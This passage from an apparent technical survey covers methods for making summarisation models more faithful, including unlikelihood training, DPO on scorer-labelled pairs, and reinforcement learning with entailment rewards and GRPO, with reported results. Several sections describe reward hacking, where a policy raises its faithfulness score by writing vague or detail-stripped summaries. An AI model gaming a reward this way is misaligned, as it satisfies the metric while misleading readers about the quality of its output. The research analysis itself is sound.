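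In a small human evaluation, one clinician rated summaries for ten patients. On a scale from 1 to 5, consistency with the notes averaged 1.5 with neither filtering nor rewriting, 3.2 with filtering and 3.5 with rewriting. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7 with rewriting, perhaps because the model revised each sentence independently of the others.

### Penalising only the unsupported words

An unfaithful summary usually contains plenty of good material. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) keeps this material by leaving only the unsupported words out of the loss. The model still reads these words as context but doesn't learn to produce them. A version of DAE trained on 2,000 human-annotated summaries identified the unsupported words. Seven people then judged summaries of 50 XSum articles. The average share of "factual" verdicts was 46.5%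 with this masking, 39.1% with loss truncation and 37.4% with ordinary training.

Masking stops the model from learning an error but doesn't teach it to avoid one. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2025) tested training objectives meant to teach the model to avoid errors. Four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote 111,897 summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked unsupported passages in 43% of the summaries. In the unfaithful CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest of the four models on that dataset, only 8% of the tokens were unsupported, so dropping those summaries would discard mostly supported text.

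In unlikelihood training, a faithful summary contributes the usual loss and an unfaithful one contributes a penalty on its unsupported words alone:

faithful: −(1 − ε) × Σ log *p*

unfaithful: −ε × Σ log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to a word, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. Gradient ascent uses ε × Σ log *p* for the unsupported words instead. That expression has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering a word's probability even after the word has become improbable. The unlikelihood penalty approaches zero as *p* does, and so does its effect on training. Gradient ascent helped only with ε around 0.01, and at high values it left the model unable to write coherently, while unlikelihood training still worked at 0.7.

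Task vector negation fine-tunes one copy of a model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original weights and subtracts a fraction of the second copy's changes.

The baseline was plain filtering, which means training only on the faithful summaries. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. SAMSum is the collection of chats, and G-Eval is a grade out of 5 from GPT-4o.

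| Method | G-Eval: CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum | XSum | AlignScore: CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.733 | 4.581 | 4.585 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.737 | 4.641 | 4.632 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Unlikelihood | 4.796 | 4.749 | 4.702 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Task vector negation | 4.785 | 4.760 | 4.686 | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.935 |

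The gains over filtering are consistent but small. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and gave the G-Eval grades, so AlignScore is the more independent check. Huang and colleagues had no human ratings and did not report how long the summaries were or how much they copied from the source. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, unlikelihood training raised AlignScore on XSum from 0.855 to 0.895, while task vector negation lowered it to 0.841.

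### Models that already summarise well

Human-written references may do more harm than good for a model that can summarise from an instruction alone. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, gave GPT-4 five doctor-written summaries as examples in its prompt. Two medical annotators found an average of 0.70 unsupported or wrong facts in each summary GPT-4 produced. The average was 0.40 with hand-cleaned versions of the examples and 0.45 with no examples, which suggests that cleaning mostly removed the harm done by the original examples.

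Llama 2, a weaker model, averaged 2.60 such errors per summary when the team fine-tuned it on 100 examples, and 1.55 when they first cleaned those examples by hand. It left out about as many key facts as before (3.73 against 3.77). Each average covers only 20 summaries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Filtering therefore still makes sense when there is another reason to fine-tune, such as a fixed house format, a specialised kind of document or the need for a small model that is cheap to run. The training summaries can then come from a stronger model, and the scorer can filter out that model's occasional errors. A filter that deletes more claims also leaves shorter texts, which can look more faithful just because they are shorter. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which compared filters on human-written and model-generated texts about named entities, controlled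 for this by filtering the datasets further to equalise their length. If a few hundred examples are enough, people can check all of them and use the scores only to decide which to check first.

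## Training on preference pairs labelled by scores

Preference pairs show a model which of two plausible summaries is more faithful, a comparison it doesn't get from imitating filtered or rewritten summaries. They need no reference summary, because the model can write both summaries and a scorer can mark the better one.

### From two scores to a label

The simplest rule prefers whichever summary scores higher. Ye and colleagues apply it with two scorers at once. SBERTScore represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, finds the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence, and averages these similarities. SummaC instead scores how strongly the source sentences entail the summary sentences. Both scorers are weaker than the best ones but take little compute.

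Suppose an article reports that a council approved 120 new homes although residents objected, and the summariser writes two versions:

- A: "A council has approved plans for 120 homes despite objections from residents."
- B: "A council has approved plans for 120 homes after a campaign by residents."

In an invented example, SBERTScore gives summary A 0.81 and summary B 0.79, while SummaC gives them 0.74 and 0.31. Both scorers rank A higher, so A becomes the preferred summary and B the rejected one. If SBERTScore had given B 0.83 instead, the two scorers would rank the summaries differently, and the pair would be excluded from the training data. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so SBERTScore's 0.02 counts as much as SummaC's 0.43.

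This agreement filter improves the labels less if the scorers make the same mistakes. If each scorer orders 70% of pairs correctly, roughly SummaC's accuracy on BUMP's minimal pairs, and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs, both are wrong on 9%, and they disagree on 42%. About 84% of the labels they agree on are then correct. But Ye and colleagues found disagreement on only 27% to 37% of pairs, so either the scorers are more than 70% accurate on this material or they share some mistakes. With 70% accuracy and 30% disagreement, both would be wrong on 15% of all pairs, and the filter would raise the share of correct labels only from 70% to 79%. Checking about a hundred of the remaining labels by hand would help distinguish these cases.

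### The DPO loss

Most methods in this section train on their pairs with DPO, which comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is the document, *y*⁺ the preferred summary and *y*⁻ the rejected one. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of a summary under the model being trained, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is its probability under the fixed starting model. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A higher value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the starting model. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

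At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of summary A and halves that of B, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.5, σ returns 2/3 and the loss falls to 0.41. Each step also gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Here the pair's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

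The formula follows from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward *r* while a KL penalty limits the distance from the starting model. The best policy for that goal is

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β ) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities of all possible summaries of *x* add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π/π₀) + β log *Z*(*x*). *Z* is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both summaries of a document, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the probability of preferring *y*⁺ is σ of that difference, a standard model of choices known as Bradley–Terry. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

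Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, it can fall even when the preferred summary becomes less likely. It would also be 0.41 if A fell to half its original probability and B to an eighth. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the probability of preferred answers likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the probability moves to other answers that are just as good. But in tests with one-token answers, when the two answers in a pair were similar in meaning, the tokens whose probability rose the most often meant the opposite of the preferred answer. Anyone training a summariser this way should therefore track the probability of the preferred summaries as well as the loss.

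### Two forerunners

Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, trained on whole rankings. A summariser writes several candidates for an article, and either BARTScore or DAE ranks them. For every candidate *S*ᵢ that ranks above another candidate *S*ⱼ, the loss is

max(0, *f*(*S*ⱼ) − *f*(*S*ᵢ) + *j* − *i*)

where *i* and *j* are the ranks and *f* is the model's log-probability for a candidate, adjusted for length. The penalty disappears once the model favours the better candidate by a margin that grows with the distance in rank. Chern and colleagues added this to the ordinary loss on the reference summary and used only 1,000 articles per dataset.

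An expert annotator judged that the articles fully supported 99% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries when either BARTScore or DAE had ranked the candidates, compared with 76% when ROUGE had. On XSum, the figures were 51% with BARTScore, 50% with DAE and 38% with ROUGE. The differences from ROUGE are too large to be chance, but the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit because ranking by ROUGE rewards similarity to the XSum references, including their unsupported details. Human ratings of the summariser's output before this training would have been a better baseline.

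Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, labelled preference pairs without a scorer. They always preferred the beam-search summary to a randomly sampled one, because beam search is more faithful on average, and trained with DPO. For BART on XSum, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 66.4 and ROUGE-L barely changed. AlignScore rose further, to 68.9, when the preferred summaries came from the slow lookahead method of Wan and colleagues.

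The rule failed badly when the rejected summary came from greedy decoding. On TL;DR, GPT-J, an older language model with 6 billion parameters, dropped from 89.2 to 52.0. Its ROUGE-L fell from 26.7 to 0.9, so it had more or less stopped summarising. Choi and colleagues blame the similarity of the two summaries. Repeating the training with new beam-search summaries from the model caused a different problem, because the output copied more from the source with each round.

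Choi and colleagues asked people to compare summaries of 100 Reddit posts by the new model and by one trained by DPO on human preferences. People chose the new model's summary 51 times, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately took 50 posts where the new model's summary had the higher AlignScore and 50 where the other model's did. People chose the summary with the higher AlignScore for 69 of the 100 posts, which is a more useful result.

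### Near-identical pairs with better labels

Ye and colleagues also paired a model's own outputs, but used their two scorers to label which was better. They wanted the summaries in a pair to be as similar as possible, so that style and structure could not explain the label. They therefore paired the best candidate from beam search with either the second-best candidate or the greedy summary.

Their results for BART on XSum show how much the labels matter. The model scored 61.9 on AlignScore before training.

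| Summaries in each pair | Similarity (0–100) | AlignScore, beam output always preferred | AlignScore, labels from two scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best beam candidates | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Best beam candidate and greedy summary | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Best beam candidate and random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

Training on pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries makes the model much worse when Choi's rule labels them, but raises the score by 24 points when a scorer labels the same kind of pair, so the similarity of the summaries can't alone explain the drop. When two summaries are nearly equal, the beam-search one is often not the more faithful, so a rule that always prefers it mislabels many pairs.

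Random samples make less useful pairs because they score so far below beam-search summaries that the model can tell the two apart without learning much about subtle errors.

The next table gives the main results. BART and GPT-J had already been fine-tuned on each dataset, while LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started from their released versions. The last two columns show how often ChatGPT preferred the trained model's summary to the original model's, based on 500 documents per dataset.

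| Model | AlignScore, XSum | AlignScore, TL;DR | ChatGPT preference, XSum | ChatGPT preference, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 | 51.4% | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 44.2% | 46.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 | 42.0% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek, distilled | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 | 39.0% | 40.8% |

BART gained 24.7 points on XSum and ended slightly above LLaMA without this training, though LLaMA is about seven times its size. The newer models gained between 0.7 and 2.6 points. Each figure after training is the better of two runs, one for each kind of pair. Choosing the better run matters little for BART's gain but more for the newer models' small gains. LLaMA gained 2.6 points on XSum with one kind of pair and 1.0 with the other.

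Training on labels from a single scorer was risky. Ye and colleagues tried each of the two scorers alone in 16 settings (four models, two datasets and two kinds of pair), and 13 of the 32 runs ended with a lower AlignScore than the original model. SummaC alone took GPT-J from 59.7 to 54.1 on XSum. With both scorers, all 16 settings improved on the original, even without the filter that drops disputed pairs. Adding the filter helped further in 11 of the 16, but GPT-J on TL;DR did better without it, reaching 95.6. Most of the protection against lower scores therefore came from the second scorer, and the filter helped less reliably.

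It is less clear how much the summaries themselves improved, since nobody rated them by hand. AlignScore was not used for the labelling, but it works much like SummaC, so the two are likely to share blind spots. SBERTScore is especially weak on XSum, where each summary is one sentence long. The score is then just that sentence's similarity to the closest source sentence, so a copied sentence gets full marks. Ye and colleagues do not report how much the summaries copy from the source or how long they are.

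ChatGPT preferred the original model's summaries in seven of eight comparisons, which adds to the doubt. In five of them, the margin was too large to be chance. Its stated reason was usually that the original summaries had more detail. Ye and colleagues conclude that training taught the models to leave out details that might be wrong. That can be reasonable, but part of the rise in AlignScore may come from leaving out details. However, in a separate test, ChatGPT found more error-free summaries after training, which suggests that some of the gain in faithfulness is real.

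### Making the rejected summary worse on purpose

A pair doesn't need a scorer to label it if the way it is made already determines which summary is preferred. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses a hallucination detector to guide how a draft is revised, then labels the revised summary as preferred over the draft.

*TrueBrief* instead uses the reference summary as the preferred one and damages a copy of it to make the rejected one. A program finds names, numbers and other entities in the reference, and a language model replaces them with false but similar values. Llama-3.1-8B then paraphrases some sentences and adds unsupported details. The rest of the summary stays the same so that the model being trained learns from the errors instead of the style.

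The method was tested on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. A GPT-4o judge measured the share of statements that the source supported.

| Parameters | Original model | Fine-tuned on references | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappears at 3 billion parameters. It is uncertain even for the smallest model, where the standard deviation is 0.04 and a fuller version of the same results gives the first two figures as 0.74 and 0.75. The smallest model's completeness rose from 2.57 to 2.66 out of 5, so it didn't become more faithful by leaving things out.

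The kind of damage seemed to matter. For the smallest model, swapping entities alone gave a score of 0.71, below the 0.73 without any pairs. Adding light paraphrasing raised the score to 0.77, but heavy paraphrasing took it back to 0.71. Heavily rewritten summaries may differ so much in style that the model learns the style rather than faithfulness. Using three rejected summaries for each preferred one did no better than using one. All these differences are small compared with the variation between results, so they are only weak evidence.

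Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, studied more systematically how much to damage the rejected summaries. They generated each token with one of two models, chosen at random. One was a fine-tuned model that reads the document, and the other was its pre-trained version, which doesn't. A setting α gives the probability of using the model without the document. When α was low, the rejected summaries were close to the references, training lowered the probability of both, and the output began to repeat itself. When α was high, the rejected summaries were so easy to tell from the references that the model learned almost nothing. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

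This seems to contradict the success of near-identical pairs. A likely explanation is that many lightly damaged texts contain no real error but are still labelled "rejected", since no scorer checks them. Near-identical pairs need labels based on an actual difference in faithfulness.

With a suitable α, Llama-2-7B's AlignScore on XSum rose from 56.3 to 65.1, while its ROUGE-L fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues had people compare only table descriptions, not summaries. People judged the new model's descriptions more faithful in 40% of cases and the ordinary fine-tuned model's in 15%.

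### Labels from a large language model

The best human evidence for training on scored pairs comes from *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen models, from BART to GPT-4-turbo, summarised 14,000 documents of seven kinds. Llama-3-70B then graded each summary on the share of its sentences that were faithful, the share of key facts it covered, and the share of its sentences that contained a key fact. In each pair, the preferred summary had to average at least 80% across these grades, and the rejected one had to average at least 20 points less. Ye and colleagues instead accept any difference on which the scorers agree.

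Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 92,000 such pairs and had people check summaries of 70 documents. Faithfulness rose from 0.902 to 0.980, above the 0.953 scored by the 70-billion-parameter model without this training. Coverage of key facts rose from 0.636 to 0.697, so the gain did not come from leaving out the main points.

Training on pairs labelled by a weak labeller, Llama-3-8B itself, lowered faithfulness to 0.868. The model gave each summary a single overall grade from 1 to 5, and most of its grades were 3 or 4, which left little basis for choosing between summaries. The same kind of grade from the larger model raised faithfulness to 0.947.

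In automatic evaluation, labelling pairs by the average of all three grades instead of by faithfulness alone lowered faithfulness by about one point, from 0.942 to 0.931, but raised coverage of key facts by nearly four points, from 0.577 to 0.614. Adding pairs eventually stopped improving faithfulness, and summarisers trained on 23,000 pairs were as faithful as those trained on 92,000.

### Pairs or direct rewards

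The main practical advantage of pairs is that all the scoring happens before training. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new summaries during training, and each needs a score at once. Labelling 50,000 pairs takes 100,000 scores, however long training lasts, so using a slow but accurate judge is practical. People can also inspect the labels and remove bad ones before they affect the model.

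Training on pairs also seems more stable. Ye and colleagues first tried using scores directly as rewards and often saw catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before, unless both the summariser and the scorer were large. They never saw it with pairs, but they published no results comparing the two. Song and colleagues did publish a comparison, in which DPO raised faithfulness from 0.864 to 0.931, while PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it to 0.842. But PPO had to use a separate reward model trained on the grades, and they think this model judged summaries poorly. The result is therefore weak evidence about using a good scorer directly. DPO can also fail, as the collapse of GPT-J shows.

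Pairs also make the absolute value of a score less important. If a scorer rates every summary of a technical report 0.2 too low, the order within each pair stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift would not change the best policy in reinforcement learning either, so the larger benefit of pairs is that they make it easier to combine scorers with different scales. SBERTScore and SummaC spread their scores very differently, and adding them up as a reward would require choosing weights. Comparing only which summary each scorer rates higher avoids this, though it discards how much higher the rating is. The benefit also depends on the labelling rule, because a fixed threshold such as 80% only works if 80% means about the same for every kind of document.

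Offline preference pairs show the errors of the starting model, but the summariser may begin to make different errors as training changes it. Correcting those requires new summaries and new labels. Training on pairs also does not remove the scorer's biases. In the question-answering experiment by Pham and colleagues, DPO on pairs ranked by support raised the copied share of answers from 38.8% to 53.4%. The share still rose to 44.9% when both answers in each pair copied about equally.

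## Reinforcement learning with the score as reward

Reinforcement learning scores new summaries throughout training, so it can correct errors that the summariser did not make at the start. In each round, the policy samples summaries for a batch of documents, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes each summary more or less likely depending on its rating. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, each summary *y* of a document *x* changes the model's weights by an amount proportional to

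(*r* − *b*) × gradient of log π(*y*|*x*)

The gradient is the direction that makes the summary more likely, *r* is its reward, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward. Without a baseline, a reward between 0 and 1 would raise the probability of every sampled summary, even bad ones. Subtracting a baseline raises the probability of only the summaries that do better than expected. The methods below differ mainly in what they reward and where they get the baseline.

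### The reference summary as a stand-in for the source

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used entailment as a reward but did not show the classifier the article. It took the human-written reference summary as the premise and each generated sentence as the hypothesis, and the average probability of entailment was the score. Very short sentences are easy to entail, so they multiplied the score by a length factor:

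reward = average entailment × (tokens in the generated summary / tokens in the reference)

The baseline was the reward for the model's greedy summary of the same article. The training loss also included part of the ordinary loss on the reference summary to keep the output readable.

They left out the article, arguing that the article entails the reference, so whatever the reference entails must also follow from the article. They also tried the whole article as the premise, but it worked less well, probably because the classifier's training data had no premises that long.

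The entailment reward raised the average entailment score on CNN/DailyMail only slightly, from 27.2% to 29.0%. Training with a reward for word overlap with the reference had already raised it to 28.2%. In 100 comparisons, people judged the final model's summary more relevant than an earlier system's 55 times and less relevant 34 times. But the final model was also rewarded for including important words, so it is unclear how much the entailment reward contributed.

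The low scores suggest a problem with scoring summaries against the reference. Only about 9% of the four-word sequences in the original model's summaries were new, so the article probably supported most of what they said. The references still entailed little of it, because a reference leaves out most of what an article says. The reward therefore gives no credit for a correct detail that the reference omits. When the reference is itself unfaithful, as most are in XSum, the reward encourages unsupported details. The length factor also has no upper limit, so a summary that scores 0.5 and is twice as long as the reference gets the same reward as a fully entailed one of the reference's length.

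Comparing the summary with the source avoids these problems. This stage of training also needs no reference summaries, so it can use documents that nobody has summarised. However, the classifier must be able to handle a whole article.

### An entailment reward with a KL penalty

By 2023 such classifiers existed. Roit and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters to train a summariser of the same size, which had first learned from reference summaries in the usual way. For a complete summary, their reward adds up to

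(1 − α) × log P(entailed) − α × log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the summary. The classifier can only score a finished text, so this term is zero for every token except the last. The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the summary's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

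Suppose α is 0.1, the classifier gives a summary a 0.5 probability of entailment, and the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write it. The first term is then −0.62 and the second −0.07. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of entailment from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. The reward therefore mainly discourages summaries that the classifier clearly rejects.

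The formula for the best policy that underlies DPO also applies here. With this reward it becomes

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × P(entailed)^((1 − α)/α) / *Z*(*x*)

The exponent is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.5 therefore keeps 1/512 of its original weight when α = 0.1 and 1/16 when α = 0.2, while a summary with a probability of 1 keeps all of its weight.

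A seemingly small change in α can have a large effect. For a difficult article, the starting model might nearly always write summaries that the classifier rates 0.3, but once in 10,000 samples write a vague sentence that it rates 1. The best policy then writes the vague sentence about 1% of the time with α = 0.2, and 84% of the time with α = 0.1. Training may stop well short of the best policy, but it moves in that direction.

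A KL penalty limits reward hacking but does not rule it out. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues that the penalty does not prevent hacking when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are too common. A probability of entailment can't exceed 1, which limits how far the classifier can overrate a summary, but the example shows that a bounded reward can still favour an empty sentence.

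A single reward at the end of a summary doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. Roit and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from an unfinished summary, and used its predictions as the baseline. This network started as a copy of the summariser and needed 5,000 training steps before its predictions were good enough for the policy to learn from.

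One training run took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips. The main search for good settings took 24 such runs, or 1,088 TPU-days. Anyone planning to use this method is likely to need compute for the search as well as the final run.

### A large gain on XSum

Roit and colleagues compared two versions of their model with ordinary supervised training, filtering and control tokens. Every method that needed a scorer used the same one. Three people rated each summary for 100 test articles, answering yes or no to whether the article supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured the main idea, and whether it was concise.

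| Training | Entailed, by the scorer | Q² | Supported, by people | Main idea | Concise | ROUGE-1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 41.1 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Filtered data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Control token | 71.6% | 43.3 | – | – | – | 45.2 | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 48.4 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
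| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 54.8 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

With α = 0.1, reinforcement learning raised the share of summaries that people found fully supported from 27.3% to 56.6%. The published margins of error, about five points either way, are somewhat too narrow because they treat three ratings of one summary as independent, but a 29-point difference is far too large to be chance. The four-point gain from filtering could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning therefore produced a much larger improvement with the same scorer, presumably because filtering only changes which references the model imitates, while the reward penalises the model's own mistakes.

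The two reinforcement learning models differ in sampling temperature as well as in α. The model with α = 0.1 was trained at a temperature of 1, which makes sampling more random than the other model's 0.3. In a separate comparison, raising the temperature and lowering α each increased the entailment rate and reduced ROUGE. Roit and colleagues think that more random sampling lets the policy explore summaries further from the references.

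The fall in ROUGE is not much of a concern on XSum because many of its reference summaries are unfaithful. The model also showed little sign of wholesale copying, as density rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

The shorter summaries are harder to judge. Ratings for main idea and conciseness both rose, which suggests that the summaries were not empty. However, nobody rated completeness, and the instructions defined a concise summary as one without unnecessary details. A summary that lost a useful secondary detail could therefore score higher on conciseness and no lower on main idea.

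On TL;DR, the entailment rate rose from 94.1% to 99.4% and Q² from 74.3 to 77.6, while ROUGE-1 hardly changed. On CNN/DailyMail, which the model had not been trained on, the entailment rate rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. The summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences had an entailment rate of 94.6% on TL;DR, and its summaries were longer (37 words against 27). This comparison is biased towards the model trained with the entailment reward, because only that model was trained to raise this score and no people rated the summaries.

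### What the policy changed, and the errors it kept

To see how the summaries improved, Roit and colleagues followed the model with α = 0.2 through training on 200 validation articles. They picked 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had flipped between two saved versions of the model, in most cases from rejected to accepted. Some summaries had changed in several ways at once:

- 27 had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time.
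- 16 made a different claim.
- 13 replaced a specific detail with a broader description.
- 8 had swapped one person or thing for another.

In one example, a sentence about two astronauts changed from "landed in Florida" to the broader "returned to Earth". In another, a sentence about two people arrested on suspicion of manslaughter no longer gave the reason for their arrest. That sentence also changed the dead boy's age from three to four, so a flipped verdict may reflect more than the most obvious change.

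Dropping a detail that the article doesn't support corrects the summary. But the policy can also increase its reward by dropping details that are merely risky, and summaries became shorter as the penalty became weaker. The 60 examples come from the model whose summaries shrank by less than two words. The model with α = 0.1 shortened its summaries by four words on average and probably left out more details.

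Roit and colleagues trained summarisers with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters using the same settings. All three reached much higher entailment rates, but the smallest did so by writing summaries half as long as the references. They suggest that a larger policy can satisfy both parts of the reward more easily. They also note that the KL penalty's effectiveness depends on the quality of the starting model, and a small one may not assign a low probability to an uninformative summary. With the sampling temperature set to 0.3 for stability, however, the smallest model raised its entailment rate from 52.4% to 79.9% and still averaged 17.7 words per summary.

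The best model's remaining errors were mostly small. A majority of raters rejected 39 of its 100 summaries. Of these, 28 had added a small detail, usually a name, number, place or role. Five contradicted the article and five contained major inventions. The classifier had accepted most of the added details, including Kevin O'Malley's job as ambassador. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on world knowledge instead of the article.

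At the end of training, the score was 94.7%, while the raters' figure was 56.6%. The gap had been almost as large at the start, so the score greatly overstated how faithful the summaries were but measured their improvement roughly accurately. Some of the gap reflects strict raters, who were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation and agreed unanimously on only 60% of the summaries.

More training on this reward would not have helped much. The classifier rejected about 5% of the final summaries, while people rejected 43%. If the rated summaries are typical, the classifier accepted nearly nine tenths of the summaries that still had errors. The reward provides almost no training signal for correcting those errors, so further progress requires a better scorer.

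### Comparing each summary with its group

A value network makes training more complicated and takes up about as much memory as the summariser. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024 that became popular for training models to reason, does without one. It samples several summaries of the same document and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of summary *i*, which replaces *r* − *b* in the update, is

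*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Take the article about a council that approved 120 new homes although residents objected. The policy writes four summaries, and the scorer gives them these invented rewards:

| Summary | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A council has approved 120 homes despite objections from residents. | 0.90 | +0.78 |
| A council has approved 120 homes despite 300 objections. | 0.50 | −0.47 |
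| A council has approved 120 homes after a campaign by residents. | 0.20 | −1.41 |
| A council has made a decision about housing. | 1.00 | +1.09 |

The four rewards have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so the first summary's advantage is 0.25/0.32 = 0.78. Training makes every token of the first and last summaries more likely and every token of the other two less likely. This correctly discourages the invented number and the false campaign, but it encourages the vague last summary more than the good first one, because the reward measures only whether the source supports the summary.

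GRPO limits how far one group can move the policy. For each token, let *w* be its current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the summary. The algorithm maximises the smaller of *wA* and *wA* with *w* limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, once a token from the first summary has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of including it in the reward. The penalty therefore doesn't affect how the summaries in a group rank.

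Applying GRPO to summaries requires only a suitable reward. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses the same formula with a weighted sum of two rewards, one for covering the right topics and one for length.

### When the scores in a group are nearly equal

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the differences between rewards are. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 give the same advantages, although the four summaries may be equally faithful and the difference may be noise in the scorer. This matters for faithfulness scorers because many return values close to 0 or 1, and a good summariser will often produce groups in which every score is high.

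A yes/no scorer has a related problem. If seven of eight summaries pass, the one that fails gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how dividing by the group's standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups that are almost unanimous. Measured by the sum of absolute advantages, a group split seven to one carries 66% as much weight as an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division.

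The extra weight is useful if the lone rejected summary is actually unfaithful, but with a good summariser it often isn't. The yes/no scorer from the reranking example accepts 90% of faithful summaries and 20% of unfaithful ones. If 95% of the summaries are faithful, about 70% of those it rejects are faithful too, so most of these large penalties go to faithful summaries.

If all summaries in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that document. At a pass rate of 95%, about what Roit and colleagues reached, this would happen in roughly two thirds of groups of eight if all documents were equally difficult. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a variant called DAPO leaves such groups out. This saves computation but doesn't help with noise in graded scores.

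*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a further bias, which comes from dividing each output's loss by its length. An unfaithful summary of 40 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one with 20, so training favours longer unfaithful summaries. Among faithful summaries it favours shorter ones, because they get more reinforcement per token. The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, stops dividing by either length or the standard deviation. This seems safer with a noisy faithfulness scorer, because a reward difference of 0.01 then has only a hundredth of the effect of a difference of 1.

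### Clinical notes

Doctors' notes are a natural use for such rewards because the conversation with the patient is available as a source and errors can be costly. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write notes from these conversations. GPT-4o first extracts a list of claims from each conversation, once, and the team stores the list. During training, the policy writes three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o splits each into claims and checks them. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the stored claims that the note contains. The reward is

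10 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

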